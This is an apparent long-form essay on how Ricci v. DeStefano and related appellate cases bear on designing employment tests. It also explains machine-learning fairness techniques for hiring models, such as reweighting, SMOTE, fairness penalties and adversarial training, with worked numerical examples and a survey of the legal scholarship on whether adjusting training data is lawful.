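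The Court then asked when the threat of a disparate-impact lawsuit could justify a race-based action. The firefighters argued that it never could, or that it could only if the employer was actually violating the law. The majority thought the first position ignored Congress's decision to ban both kinds of discrimination. It thought the second would bring voluntary compliance "to a near standstill", because employers could rarely be certain they were violating the law. The city argued that a good-faith belief should be enough, but the majority feared that employers would then discard useful tests at the slightest sign of a disparity, which would amount to a quota system.

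Kennedy took a middle position from constitutional cases about governments that had used racial preferences to remedy past discrimination. An employer may discriminate intentionally to avoid or remedy a disparate impact only if it has a strong basis in evidence to believe that it would otherwise be liable for that impact. A large disparity establishes only the first step of a disparate-impact claim, so the employer also needs strong evidence either that the test was not job-related and consistent with business necessity or that the employer refused an equally valid alternative with less impact.

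According to the publisher's headnotes to the Second Circuit's *United States v. Brennan* (2011), the employer must have this evidence when it acts, and the standard is objective. A memo recording a lawyer's fears would therefore count for little without evidence about the test itself.

New Haven failed on both points. The majority considered the exams clearly job-related, citing the care IOS had taken and the city's failure to request the technical report its contract provided for. The majority also rejected all three less discriminatory alternatives the city proposed.

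The city first suggested weighting the written and oral exams 30/70 instead of 60/40. If one candidate scores 90 on the written exam and 70 on the oral, and another scores 75 and 85, the first leads 82 to 79 at 60/40, but the second leads 82 to 76 at 30/70. In New Haven, the change would have put two Black candidates in contention for lieutenant and one for captain. But the city had no evidence that 60/40 was arbitrary or that 30/70 was equally valid, and the majority added that the change "could well have violated" section 703(l).

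The next suggestion was banding, which would have meant rounding scores to the nearest whole number and treating everyone with the same rounded score as tied. Four Black candidates and one Hispanic candidate would then have been eligible. The Court held that if the city had seen the results and then adopted banding to make minority scores appear higher, it would have violated section 703(l). Finally, the city pointed to assessment centres, but the majority found no adequate evidence that one was available in 2003 or would have had less adverse impact.

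The text of section 703(l) does not settle whether a change that applies to everyone can be an adjustment "on the basis of" race. The passages on weighting and banding partly answer that question. New Haven would have rounded every candidate's score, but the Court still regarded this as forbidden if the city did it after seeing the results and for a racial reason. By the same logic, an employer could not safely lower a pass mark for everyone once it knew which candidates the new mark would let in.

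This also makes Nassau County's method look risky. Counting only nine of the 25 sections is the same as giving the other sixteen a weight of zero, and the committee did this after seeing the results by race. However, the committee was choosing how to produce final scores, not replacing a weighting already fixed by contract, and it refused to sacrifice validity to minimize impact. The *Ricci* majority did not discuss *Hayden*, so it is uncertain whether these differences would be enough to make the method lawful. An employer could avoid the problem by testing the sections on a different group and fixing the scoring before any applicant takes the exam.

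### What the Court said about test design

Just before stating its holding, the majority contrasted New Haven's refusal with steps taken earlier in the process. It did not question efforts to give all groups a fair chance to apply and take part. Kennedy wrote that Title VII lets an employer consider, "before administering a test or practice, how to design that test or practice" so that everyone has a fair opportunity "regardless of their race". He added that inviting comments on fairness during test design can provide a basis for open discussion.

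This passage is dictum, a remark that was not needed to decide the case, because nobody had asked for a ruling on oversampling or any other design step. The firefighters wanted the city to use the exam results and had no reason to attack the way IOS had produced the exams. In their question to the U.S. Supreme Court, they called the exam "content-valid" and the selection process "race-neutral". The city criticised its own exams, but not for giving minority officers too large a role. The sentence right after the design passage begins "We hold only" and states the strong-basis test. Lower courts are not strictly bound by dicta, but they usually take the Supreme Court's dicta seriously.

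The rest of the opinion gives the passage some support. When the majority explained why the exams were job-related, it mentioned that IOS had "made sure that minorities were overrepresented" in the job analyses. Near the end, it praised the city for ensuring "broad racial participation in the design of the test itself and its administration", and called the process open and fair. The five justices probably saw nothing wrong with what IOS had done, since it would be strange to cite an unlawful step as proof that an exam was sound. But they did not consider and reject an argument against it, and the opinion would carry much more weight on this point if they had.

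IOS made sure that it heard from minority officers about the job, and Kennedy's words clearly fit that step. It is less clear which other design steps they cover. They might cover drafting several exams, predicting each racial group's pass rates, and picking the exam with the smallest gap, but Kennedy did not mention such a comparison, and there is no indication that IOS made one.

The New York Times adopted the wider reading when it reported that the decision lets employers consider potential racial impact "during the test-design stage". The quoted phrase comes from Kennedy's sentence about inviting comments, and the words "potential racial impact" are the newspaper's. There is still a good argument for the wider reading. An employer can hardly avoid a needless disparate impact without estimating it, and under the Uniform Guidelines, employers should look for alternatives with less impact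 when they validate a test. If considering likely impact were itself disparate treatment, Title VII would penalise employers for following the government's advice.

The argument for a narrower reading starts from the majority's premise that New Haven's rejection of exam results because of their racial distribution was disparate treatment, whatever the city's motive. Rejecting a draft exam because of its predicted racial distribution looks similar. Kennedy also wrote of a "fair opportunity", which is not the same as similar pass rates.

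The majority's main reason for treating the two stages differently was that candidates had relied on the exam. Many had studied for months. Frank Ricci, the lead plaintiff, is dyslexic and said he had spent more than $1,000 on study materials and on paying a neighbour to read them onto tape. While an exam is still being designed, nobody has prepared for it on the announced terms. But reliance can't be the whole explanation, because a job applicant who has not prepared can still sue for disparate treatment. The majority wrote that the injury in New Haven arose only "in part" from the candidates' expectations. Another possible reason is that while an employer is still designing a test, no identifiable person has won anything that a different design would take away. The opinion does not develop that idea, which became important when scholars argued about adjusting a model's training data.

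### Scalia, Alito and Ginsburg

Justice Scalia joined the majority opinion in full but wrote separately. He doubted that Title VII's disparate-impact provisions were constitutional, because they push employers to make decisions based on racial outcomes. He wrote that an employer who sets no quota but intentionally designs its hiring practices to achieve the same end would still be discriminating, "just one step up the chain".

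This is the statement in the case most unfavourable to race-conscious design, but no other justice signed Scalia's opinion, and his example is extreme. He also joined the passage allowing employers to design a test for fair opportunity. The two positions are consistent if there is a real difference between giving everyone a fair chance and aiming for a chosen racial result. In practice the difference can be slight. Someone who finds and removes questions unrelated to the job is safely within the fair-chance category. Someone who keeps revising a test until the adverse impact ratio reaches 0.8, for no other reason, is close to Scalia's example.

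The majority left the constitutional claim undecided and warned that even a strong basis in evidence might not satisfy the Equal Protection Clause.

Justice Alito, joined by Justices Scalia and Thomas, focused on the city's motives. He thought a jury could find that officials wanted to please a politically important Black constituency and used the fear of a lawsuit as a pretext. Four days after the board's first meeting, an aide to the mayor emailed colleagues that they could not simply announce their opposition to the results but had to "deliberate and arrive there". Officials also prepared a press release in case the mayor had to override the board. Even an employer that changes a test for a lawful reason can expect opponents to search its emails for evidence of an improper motive.

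Justice Ginsburg, joined by three other justices, dissented. She saw no conflict between the bans on disparate treatment and disparate impact. In her view, an employer that drops a test because it reasonably doubts the test's reliability does not act "because of" race. She would have required only that the employer have good cause to believe the test would fail the business-necessity standard. A racial disparity in the results would not be good cause by itself, and an employer that repeatedly rejected results would invite the inference that it was only seeking racial balance.

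Ginsburg thought New Haven had good cause. The city had kept a weighting from a two-decade-old union contract without considering whether it identified the best officers. Legel admitted that the exams were not designed to measure "command presence", the ability to take charge at a fire. For security reasons, the city had not let anyone in its fire department check the questions in advance. Ginsburg also cited a 1996 survey in which nearly two-thirds of municipalities used assessment centres in their promotion process. Among those that still used written exams, the median weight given to them was 30%, half of New Haven's.

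This evidence makes the majority's confidence in the exams hard to accept. IOS seems to have done careful work on the kind of exam the city had ordered, but the majority never explained why that kind of exam was a good way to choose fire officers. It presumed that the union and the city had a rational reason for agreeing on the 60/40 weighting, but a rational reason doesn't establish that the weighting was necessary to the business.

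Ginsburg was closer to the majority on test design than the rest of her dissent suggests. She answered the objection to a 30/70 weighting by pointing out that nobody proposed to alter the results of the exams already given. The argument was that the city could have chosen a better option "when it initially decided what selection process to use". She evidently assumed that an employer may choose the weights in advance partly because of their racial effect. The majority's objections to reweighting and banding concerned a city that already had its results, so they don't contradict that assumption.

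A FindLaw column also criticized the Court for requiring a strong basis in evidence, which the text of Title VII does not mention, and for not sending the case back for trial. Both criticisms are fair. Ginsburg had noted that the constitutional cases behind the standard involved explicit racial preferences, such as laying off white teachers while keeping minority teachers with less seniority. Abandoning a doubtful exam is much milder. She also noted that the Court normally lets lower courts apply a new rule first. Because the majority decided the case itself and found the evidence insufficient, employers had no example of sufficient evidence to follow.

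### Maraschiello and the replacement of a test

After *Ricci*, the Second Circuit continued to distinguish between setting up a procedure and undoing its results. In *Brennan*, white male custodial workers sued after New York City's school board settled a discrimination case by giving retroactive seniority to their Hispanic, Black, Asian and female colleagues. The court held that the seniority awards were not an affirmative action plan, because they benefited particular individuals. An employer may have such a plan if it establishes procedures beforehand that are designed to promote equal opportunity, but it needs an individual justification to throw out the results afterwards.

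This helps employers, but less than *Hayden* does. Under *Hayden*, an employer that redesigns a test and scores everyone alike has not discriminated and needs no defence. If the redesign counts as affirmative action, the employer may have to satisfy the conditions of *Weber* and *Johnson*, including a manifest imbalance in its workforce.

The same court applied the design passage in *Maraschiello v. City of Buffalo Police Department*. Mark Maraschiello, a white captain, came first in a 2006 exam for promotion to inspector. Judge Wesley (2013) recounts that the city was then facing lawsuits over its civil service exams. In October 2006 it hired a psychologist, Nancy Abrams, to review the police exams. She found that the state had not updated the underlying job analysis in nearly thirty years, and that multiple-choice questions were a poor way to measure qualities such as taking command. The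 city commissioned a new exam with written and oral parts from IOS, the company that had worked for New Haven.

Maraschiello chose not to take the new exam, which was given in February and March 2008. An inspector retired on 18 March, while the old list was still in force. The city adopted the new list on 16 April and in June promoted the man at the top of it, who was also white and had come second in 2006. Maraschiello argued that the city had passed him over by waiting for a test it had adopted "for a racial reason".

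The court ruled for the city. Buffalo's problem was "with the test itself, rather than with a particular set of results", and it had been preparing the replacement for more than a year. Wesley acknowledged some evidence that the city partly wanted more racially balanced results, but reasoned that even if it did, a general overhaul of the promotion requirements was not the kind of race-based adverse action that the Supreme Court had condemned in New Haven. He then cited the design passage as something that *Ricci* "specifically permits", making the Supreme Court's dictum part of an appellate court's reasoning.

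Maraschiello's case was weak in other respects, which limits what the decision can support. He had been eligible for promotion for over a year, nobody had prevented him from taking the new exam, and the job went to another white man. Abrams had also given the city reasons unrelated to race for replacing the old exam. An employer whose only objection to a test is its racial results would have much less to rely on.

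Wesley also wrote that *Ricci* applies whenever an employer intentionally discriminates to avoid or remedy a disparate impact, not only when it discards results, and that *Ricci* does not limit what can count as disparate treatment. A redesign could therefore still be unlawful if it treated people differently by race. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case, *Maraschiello v. City of Buffalo Police Dep't*, in October 2013, which does not mean that it endorsed the lower court's decision.

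*Hayden*, *Brennan* and *Maraschiello* all come from one appeals court, and judges elsewhere do not have to follow them. A statement by the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, suggests a different view. In *Chicago Firefighters Local 2 v. Chicago* (2001), Judge Posner wrote that banding would be forbidden "if banding were adopted in order to make lower black scores seem higher". On this view, a racial purpose can make a scoring rule unlawful even though the rule applies to everyone, and Posner did not limit the point to rules adopted after an exam.

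The U.S. Supreme Court quoted that sentence in *Ricci* while discussing a city that had already reviewed its test results. The two appeals courts may therefore agree about banding adopted after the results are reviewed, but they could disagree about an employer that adopts it in advance for the same purpose. Under *Hayden*, the employer could defend itself by pointing out that the rule is the same for every candidate, but under Posner's statement that would not be enough.

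## 2009–2018: Methods for adjusting a model during training

People wrote the exams in *Hayden* and *Ricci* question by question, so they could change the content directly. A screening model learns from training data, so its builder needs other ways to change it, most of which computer scientists developed between 2009 and 2018. In *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, Kamiran and Calders (2011) sought to train an accurate model on records that reflect discrimination without repeating that discrimination in its predictions. They wanted to use sex or ethnicity only during training. They argued that using the trait at prediction time would contradict the goal of making decisions independent of it and could create legal problems.

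The methods differ mainly in what the builder changes. *Whither Bias Goes, I Will Go* (Hickman, Huynh and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 328 articles with hiring in mind and counted 264 mentions of methods that change the training data, 256 of methods that change the training procedure, and 92 of methods that change the finished model's output.

### Reweighting

Calders, Kamiran and a colleague proposed reweighting in 2009, the year of the *Ricci* decision. The builder attaches a weight to each past record, and the training procedure then treats an error on a heavy record as more serious than an error on a light one. The weight is:

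P(group) × P(outcome) ÷ P(group and outcome)

The numerator is the share of applicants who would have a given combination of group and outcome if the two were unrelated, and the denominator is the share who actually have it. In the example file of 1,000 applicants, 20% belong to group B and recruiters advanced 46% of all applicants, so advanced applicants from group B would make up 0.20 × 0.46 = 9.2% of the file if group and outcome were unrelated. They actually make up 6%, so each gets a weight of 9.2 ÷ 6 = 1.53.

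| Records | Actual number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, advanced | 400 | 0.92 | 368 |
| Group A, rejected | 400 | 1.08 | 432 |
| Group B, advanced | 60 | 1.53 | 92 |
| Group B, rejected | 140 | 0.77 | 108 |

The weighted selection rate is now 46% in both groups (368 of 800 and 92 of 200). Group B still accounts for 200 of the 1,000, and only the balance between its successes and failures has changed. The formula therefore does not fit Hickman and colleagues' description of reweighting as giving more weight to underrepresented groups. The builder must know every past applicant's group to calculate the weights, but the finished model can score new applicants without that information.

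Some training procedures can't handle weights. For these, Kamiran and Calders drew a new file in the same proportions, repeating some records where necessary to reach, for example, 92 successful records from group B. In another version, called preferential sampling, they copied or dropped the records closest to the line between success and failure, on the theory that discrimination most often affects borderline cases.

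They also tried changing the outcomes themselves. The number of pairs to change is the gap in selection rates multiplied by the sizes of the two groups and divided by the size of the file:

0.20 × 800 × 200 ÷ 1,000 = 32

The builder relabels 32 rejected applicants from group B as advanced and 32 advanced applicants from group A as rejected, again starting with borderline cases. Both groups now have an advancement rate of 46%, but 64 labels in the file no longer match what recruiters decided.

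Those 64 changes also show why fairness seems to reduce accuracy. A model that matched the new labels perfectly would disagree with the recruiters on 6.4% of applicants. Kamiran and Calders proved that no model that closes the gap and advances the same number of people can disagree with them on fewer. But accuracy here means agreement with the recruiters' decisions. If the recruiters were prejudiced, disagreeing with them may be an improvement, and Kamiran and Calders conceded that insisting on high accuracy is debatable when the labels come from a biased process.

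### Four forms of oversampling

Oversampling can mean four different things, and they affect the example file differently.

| What the builder adds | Group B records | Advanced | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| 200 newly collected records | 400 | about 120 | about 30% |
| 200 copies chosen at random | 400 | about 120 | about 30% |
| 80 copies of successful records | 280 | 140 | 50% |
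| 80 synthetic successful records | 280 | 140 | 50% |

Collecting new records is the only form that adds information. The table assumes that the new applicants fared like the old ones, so the gap between the groups stays the same, but the model can learn more reliably what predicts success in group B.

Randomly copying group B records gives them more influence but adds no new information and doesn't change the selection rate. According to Hickman and colleagues, balancing the number of records from each group helps most when the features predict outcomes differently in each group, and has little to correct when they predict equally well in both.

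Copying only the successful records from group B raises the group's selection rate. With 80 extra copies, each of its 60 successful people appears two or three times, and the rate rises to 50%, the same as group A's. Like reweighting, this removes the link between group and outcome from the file. Hickman and colleagues recommend this kind of oversampling partly because it requires no new data.

The best-known way to synthesise records is *SMOTE*, by Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues (2002). The program picks a record, finds one of its nearest neighbours with the same outcome, and creates a new record at a random point between them:

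new record = first record + λ × (neighbour − first record), where λ is between 0 and 1

Suppose one successful applicant has two years of experience and a typing score of 60, and a neighbour has six years and a score of 80. If λ is 0.25, the synthetic applicant has three years and a score of 65. On a set of mammography data, Chawla and colleagues found that copying the rare cases many times produced much larger decision trees (models that apply a series of yes-or-no questions) than SMOTE did, and those trees were worse at detecting the rare cases.

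The "minority" in SMOTE's full name means the rarer outcome, not a racial minority. A builder who ran it on everyone the recruiters advanced would mostly create synthetic members of group A, because 400 of those 460 people are in group A. To change the gap, the builder has to run it only on the records of successful applicants from group B, which means using race. The builder also has to assume that someone halfway between two successful applicants would have succeeded too. The method is still in use, and *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reports that the software for it has moved to Python, the main programming language for machine learning.

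Whichever form builders choose, they should set aside the test records first and leave them unaltered, as Kamiran and Calders did. Otherwise, copies of the same person's record can end up in both the training and test data, making the model look better than it is.

### Removing features

Kamiran and Calders used feature removal as a baseline. Removing only the sex column had inconsistent effects. In US census data, a model predicting high incomes favoured men by 16.48 percentage points with the column and by 16.65 points without it. In Dutch census data, removing the column cut the gap between men and women from 34.91 points to 17.92. Also removing the features most correlated with sex usually reduced both the gap and the accuracy.

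Rottman, Gardner and colleagues (2023), in *New Strategies for Addressing the Diversity–Validity Dilemma With Big Data*, describe a more selective procedure. They worked at HireVue, a company that sells video interviews. The builder trains a model on all the features and calculates a ratio for each one:

contribution to the gap between groups ÷ contribution to the predictions

The builder then drops the features with the highest ratios, retrains, and repeats until the balance between accuracy and group differences is acceptable. With several groups, the ratio gives more weight to comparisons with larger score gaps. The builder uses race and sex to calculate the ratios but not to score applicants.

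The ratio is meant to protect useful features, but does so poorly in the linear model that Rottman and colleagues used. A feature's contribution to the gap is its learned weight times the difference between the groups' averages. Its contribution to the predictions is the size of that weight times the feature's standard deviation. The weight therefore cancels out of the ratio, except for its sign. If two features differ between the groups by the same number of standard deviations and both favour the higher-scoring group, they get the same ratio, even if one predicts performance far better than the other. Rottman and colleagues acknowledge that the method can delete features strongly related to performance.

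Investigators still remove features when they are worried about legal risk. Black, Naidu and colleagues (2023), reprinted in Black and Stoyanovich's *Responsibility in the Data Science Lifecycle*, describe a review of the lending company Upstart that began in 2020. The reviewers trained models on different combinations of features and compared the disparities. They did not use the methods from the fairness literature, apparently because those methods used race to influence the model. They found a less discriminatory model that performed somewhat worse, but by then Upstart had already replaced the original.

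### Transforming features

Instead of deleting a feature that differs between groups, a builder can change its values until the groups look alike. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, do this in two steps. They find each person's percentile within their own group, then replace the person's value with the one at that percentile in a distribution midway between the groups. In symbols:

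new value = F_M⁻¹(F_g(old value))

Here F_g converts a value into a percentile within group g, and F_M⁻¹ converts a percentile back into a value on the midway distribution.

In their invented example, women's scores on the SAT, a college entrance test, average 550 with a standard deviation of 100, and men's average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. The midway distribution has an average of 475 and a standard deviation of 75. A woman with 750 and a man with 500 are each two standard deviations above their group's average, so both get 625. A builder can also stop partway:

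partly changed value = (1 − λ) × old value + λ × fully changed value

With λ at 0.5, the woman would get 687.5 and the man 562.5.

The order within each group stays the same, but the loss of accuracy varies between datasets. On a measure that counts errors on both outcomes equally, full transformation reduced accuracy from about 74% to 72% on US census data. On German credit data, accuracy fell from about 72% to 50%, which is no better than guessing.

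Feldman and colleagues also applied their method to the 118 exam results from New Haven. They combined the Black and Hispanic candidates into one group, counted everyone who scored at least 70% as promoted, and raised the adverse impact ratio above 0.8. The city could not lawfully have done this, because the method's first step is the same as in race norming. They mention that the approach resembles selection practices that had recently come under legal scrutiny.

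The legal problem applies to transformed features as well as finished exam scores. A model trained on transformed features needs new applicants' features in the same form, and the program can't transform them without using each applicant's group at prediction time. Both Rottman and colleagues and Hickman and colleagues therefore reject group-specific transformation for hiring in the United States.

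### Adding a penalty for unequal scores

Training normally looks for the learned weights that give the smallest prediction error. A builder can ask for something else by adding a penalty:

total cost = prediction error + β × (difference between the groups' average scores)²

The builder chooses β, the penalty weight. Suppose one model has an error of 0.200 and average scores of 0.50 for group A and 0.30 for group B, a gap of 0.20. A second model has a slightly larger error, 0.205, but a gap of 0.10. Training minimises the error plus β times the squared gap. If β is 0.1, this total is 0.204 for the first model and 0.206 for the second, so training favours the first, which is more accurate. If β is 1, the totals are 0.240 and 0.215, and training favours the second, which has the smaller gap. Later work studied how to set β.

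Kamishima and colleagues had published a penalty for discriminatory predictions by 2011. Rottman and colleagues later adapted the idea to hiring. Their penalty compares each group's average score with the average for everyone, so a single penalty can cover race, sex and age together. Their formula also discourages extreme weights, a common safeguard against fitting chance patterns. The type of linear model they used has a single best solution, which a computer can find directly.

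The procedure uses race or sex to calculate the penalty, but the finished model doesn't need either. Training can still use records with no group label to reduce the prediction error, but not to calculate the penalty.

Equal average scores don't guarantee equal selection rates. If group A's scores run from 30 to 70 and group B's from 45 to 55, both groups can average 50, but only people from group A can pass a cut-off of 60. A builder who cares about the adverse impact ratio has to check it at the cut-off the employer will use.

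### Adversarial training

Feldman and colleagues also devised a test of whether a set of features could produce a disparate impact. Suppose a model advances 37.5% of group A and 30% of group B, a ratio of 0.8. Someone who sees only the decisions guesses that everyone who advanced is from A and everyone else is from B. The guess is wrong for 62.5% of A and 30% of B, an average error of 46.25%, slightly better than the 50% from tossing a coin. If B's rate stayed at 30%, a lower ratio would make the error smaller. So if no program can guess applicants' groups from their features with an average error below 46.25%, no model using those features could advance 30% of group B and have a ratio below 0.8. The example file fails this test badly, because guessing that everyone in the east of the city is from group B and everyone else is from A is wrong for 20% of B and 10% of A, an average of only 15%.

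Adversarial training builds a similar test into training. In *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018) train two models together. The predictor estimates the target variable, and the adversary estimates the person's group from the predictor's score. After each step, the procedure adjusts the adversary to estimate the group more accurately, and adjusts the predictor to make that estimate less accurate while keeping its own predictions accurate.

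To adjust the predictor, the procedure calculates two gradients, which are lists showing how fast an error would grow if each learned weight increased. Let g_P be the gradient for the predictor's error and g_A the gradient for the adversary's. The procedure moves the predictor's weights in the opposite direction to:

g_P − (the part of g_P that lies along g_A) − α × g_A

Subtracting the middle term removes any change that would affect the adversary. The last term increases the adversary's error by an amount that depends on the builder's choice of α.

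Suppose a predictor has two weights, with g_P = (2, 3), g_A = (1, 0) and α = 0.5. Ordinary training would lower both weights, but lowering the first would help the adversary. The formula gives (2, 3) − (2, 0) − (0.5, 0) = (−0.5, 3), so the procedure raises the first weight slightly and lowers the second. This makes the predictor more accurate and the adversary less accurate.

If the adversary is given only the score, training pushes the model towards giving both groups the same range of scores. If the adversary is also given the true outcome, training aims instead for equal error rates between the two groups among people with the same outcome.

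Zhang and colleagues usually let the predictor see the protected trait, though they say this isn't strictly necessary. In a small simulation, they gave a model a group label *r* (0 or 1) and a measurement *u* that tended to be higher in group 1. Ordinary training produced a score based on 0.7*u* + 0.7*r*, while adversarial training produced 0.6*u* − 0.6*r* + 0.6, which subtracts points from everyone in group 1. In hiring, that would use the trait at prediction time and be very close to adding points by race, so an employer would have to keep the trait out of the predictor's inputs.

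They also tested the method on census data, where the model predicted high income from inputs that included sex. Accuracy fell only from 86.0% to 84.5%, and the error rates for men and women became nearly equal. But the share of high-earning women the model missed hardly changed, at about 45%, while the share of high-earning men it missed rose from 37% to 43%. That gap narrowed almost entirely because the model became less accurate for high-earning men. If this happened in hiring, some qualified men would lose interviews, and no additional qualified women would get them.

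Zhang and colleagues also wrote that adversarial training is "hard to get right and often touchy", and they had to increase α gradually during training to get the result they wanted. *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2021) found that existing versions removed only part of the bias and that a newly trained program could generally still detect the hidden trait. Using several adversaries trained to detect different patterns gave better and more stable results.

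### Separate cut-offs after training

A builder can also leave the model alone and give each group its own cut-off. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) shows how to do this for a standard it calls equal opportunity:

P(selected | qualified, group A) = P(selected | qualified, group B)

This is close to the standard the National Academy of Sciences committee preferred in 1989. In the committee's carpenter example, the employer would lower the pass mark for Black carpenters, or raise it for white ones, until good workers in both groups were equally likely to pass. A stricter standard, equalised odds, also requires unqualified people in each group to have the same chance of selection. An employer may have to choose some people at random to meet this stricter standard.

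Using a separate cut-off for each group is a good method in purely technical terms. Kamiran and Calders treated it as the benchmark that their own methods could approach but not beat, because an adjustment that uses each person's group draws on more information than one that doesn't. They still rejected separate cut-offs because the employer would be using each person's group when making predictions.

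Separate cut-offs for each group disadvantage identifiable people, because two applicants with the same score can get different results depending on their group. *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) makes a similar objection to methods that meet the stricter standard, which can offer members of one group odds that nobody in the other group can get. Section 703(l) prohibits separate cut-offs by race or sex for US employment tests. With reweighting or a penalty, every applicant can face the same cut-off.

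### Why balanced data can still produce an unbalanced model

Reweighting remains a standard tool. The open-source fairness toolkit AIF360 includes it and cites Kamiran and Calders. Holistic AI's *Reweighing*, the documentation for a rival toolkit, also cites them and claims that training on the weighted data "ensures that the learned model is free from discrimination". Whether the model is free from discrimination depends on why the groups' results differed.

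The earlier model that uses only home district scores the east at 37% and the west at 49%. After reweighting, it scores both at 46%, because home district affected the original scores only as a proxy for group.

Now suppose the same recruiters looked only at experience, not group, and advanced 75% of experienced applicants and 25% of the rest. Half of group A is experienced (400 of 800), but only a tenth of group B is (20 of 200), so the selection rates are again 50% and 30%. The builder applies the same weights and trains a model on experience alone.

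| | Before reweighting | After reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate in the training file, A and B | 50% and 30% | 46% and 46% |
| Score for experienced applicants | 75% | 73% |
| Score for inexperienced applicants | 25% | 27% |
| Average score, A and B | 50% and 30% | 50% and 32% |

Reweighting balances the file perfectly but barely moves the model's average scores. The ranking doesn't change, so if the employer interviews the top 420 people, it will still pick 400 from group A and 20 from group B, an adverse impact ratio of 0.2. Experience predicts success within each group, and reweighting leaves that relationship largely intact. A penalty would respond to the remaining gap because it acts on the scores directly, but experience is the model's only feature, so the model could close the gap only by ignoring it. Whether the employer should want that depends on whether the job requires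 experience. Kamiran and Calders recognised this limit and suggested that later work should allow for differences that have an acceptable explanation.

How much altering the data reduces the gap also depends on the type of model. When Kamiran and Calders applied preferential sampling to the US census data, the gap in predictions fell from 17.93 percentage points to 0.11 with a nearest-neighbour model, which copies the outcomes of similar past cases, and from 16.48 points to 3.32 with a decision tree. They concluded that altering the data works best with unstable models, whose predictions shift easily when a few records change. These two results don't fit that conclusion neatly, since decision trees were their main example of an unstable model. A more controlled test supports it better. After relabelling the data, they varied the number of similar cases the nearest-neighbour model used from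 1 to 19. As the number rose, the model became more stable and more accurate, but the gap also grew.

These methods also require the builder to control the training. An employer that gives résumés to a general-purpose language model can't reweight the text that another company used to train it. The employer can still remove information from the résumés, or train its own smaller model on features that the language model extracts.

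## 2016–2022: The dispute over whether Ricci permits adjusted training data

Kamiran and Calders kept sex and ethnicity out of their finished models partly to avoid legal trouble. Whether that is enough in the United States depends on how far the Supreme Court's remark about test design in *Ricci* extends to training a model. Legal scholars argued about this between 2016 and 2022. They were predicting what courts would do, since the decisions they cited concern exams, job advertisements and promotion lists. Near the end of the debate, Kim noted in *Race-Aware Algorithms* that there was "not yet case law on this exact point".

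### Correcting a model after its results are known

In *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst argued that once an employer has begun to hire with a model, it may correct the model only if it has a strong basis in evidence that it would otherwise lose a disparate-impact lawsuit. A year later, Kroll and colleagues, including Barocas, wrote that correcting an algorithm's results after finding a disparate impact would raise the same legal questions as New Haven's refusal to use its exam results. A public agency might even have to satisfy strict scrutiny.

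Kroll and colleagues relied on the design passage in *Ricci* to conclude that builders should deal with discrimination before a model goes into use, which they called "the safest path". One method they described was to select extra training samples from a minority group or duplicate existing ones, taking care not to fit the model too closely to unrepresentative data. On this view, an employer could add copied records before launch, but might not be allowed to add the same records after seeing how the model treated real applicants.

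Kroll and colleagues blur two kinds of correction. In one passage they discuss correcting an algorithm's results, and in another they warn that the law may bar users from "revising processes" after the fact. Suppose a model has ranked January's applicants. Reranking them because too few of the top scorers are Black is close to what New Haven did. Changing the model for February's applicants is closer to what Buffalo did when it replaced its police exam, and an appeals court allowed that replacement.

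Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, argued that nothing in *Ricci* bars an employer from changing a biased screening program if the change affects only future applicants. In her example, an employer receives thousands of applications a month for call-centre jobs. A program combines each applicant's answers to an online questionnaire with information from data brokers and picks the top 10% for further review. After several months, the employer discovers that the program disproportionately screens out applicants from racial minorities. It finds that some of the data are biasing the results without justification, and it changes the program.

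In her reading, an employer has to meet the strong-basis test only to justify disparate treatment. New Haven committed disparate treatment by taking exam results away from identifiable people who had prepared under announced terms. Next month's call-centre applicants have no result to lose, and they could hardly claim to have relied on one version of a program they can't see. New Haven also had much less freedom than most private employers because a union contract and civil service rules fixed how it promoted people.

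Kim also cited *Carroll v. City of Mount Vernon*, a 2010 decision by a federal trial court in New York. A white firefighter was near the top of a promotion list when minority firefighters complained about the city's use of it. The city left a vacancy open while its lawyers reviewed the complaints, and the list expired. The white firefighter ranked sixteenth on the next list, too low for the next openings. The court found no discriminatory intent and held that employers should be able to examine their own practices without fear of breaking the law by doing so.

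She also replied with a practical argument. Careful design can't catch every source of bias, because many lie outside the program. For example, women may score lower on a measure of job performance because supervisors mark them down, or because harassment makes their work harder. An employer may notice such problems only by checking the model's results after launch, and there is little point in checking if the law then forbids changing the model.

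On future applicants, Kim has the better argument. Under the opposite rule, an employer that found a disparity but couldn't prove its own liability would have to keep using the model, even though under the Uniform Guidelines employers should remove an adverse impact or justify it. But her emphasis on expectations does not settle whether the new model is lawful. A later applicant who loses out because of race can sue for disparate treatment without having had any expectations. Kim anticipated a version of this objection, that changing the model lowers some applicants' odds, and answered that the old odds may have been unfair. Her answer is strong if the employer can show what was wrong with the old model, but weaker if that model predicted performance well.

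### Replacing a model and repairing one

The law professor Thomas Nachbar, in *Algorithmic Fairness, Algorithmic Discrimination* (2021), distinguished rejecting an old process from choosing a new one. The call-centre employer can lawfully reject its old program and still choose an unlawful replacement. If it removes the data brokers' information for everyone, both decisions are probably lawful. If it keeps the information but gives Black applicants a lower cut-off on the questionnaire, it is race norming, and its good reasons for abandoning the old program don't make the new one lawful.

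In reply to Kim's earlier work, Bent agreed that an employer may stop using a biased algorithm, but he distinguished this from repairing one with a constraint calculated from race, such as a penalty for unequal scores. In his hypothetical, an employer tests a hiring model on sample data, fears that it will produce racial disparities, and adds a constraint before using the model. A rejected applicant then sues.

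Bent thinks this applicant has at least an initial case of disparate treatment. The person who told the computer to follow the constraint had a motive, even though the computer did not, and under *Ricci* a benevolent aim does not make a race-based act neutral. The applicant could also obtain unusually good evidence, because if the employer had to hand over its program and data, an expert could retrain the model without the constraint and see whether the applicant would have got the job. In the earlier example of an adjusted model, this test would identify the people in group A who lost their interviews.

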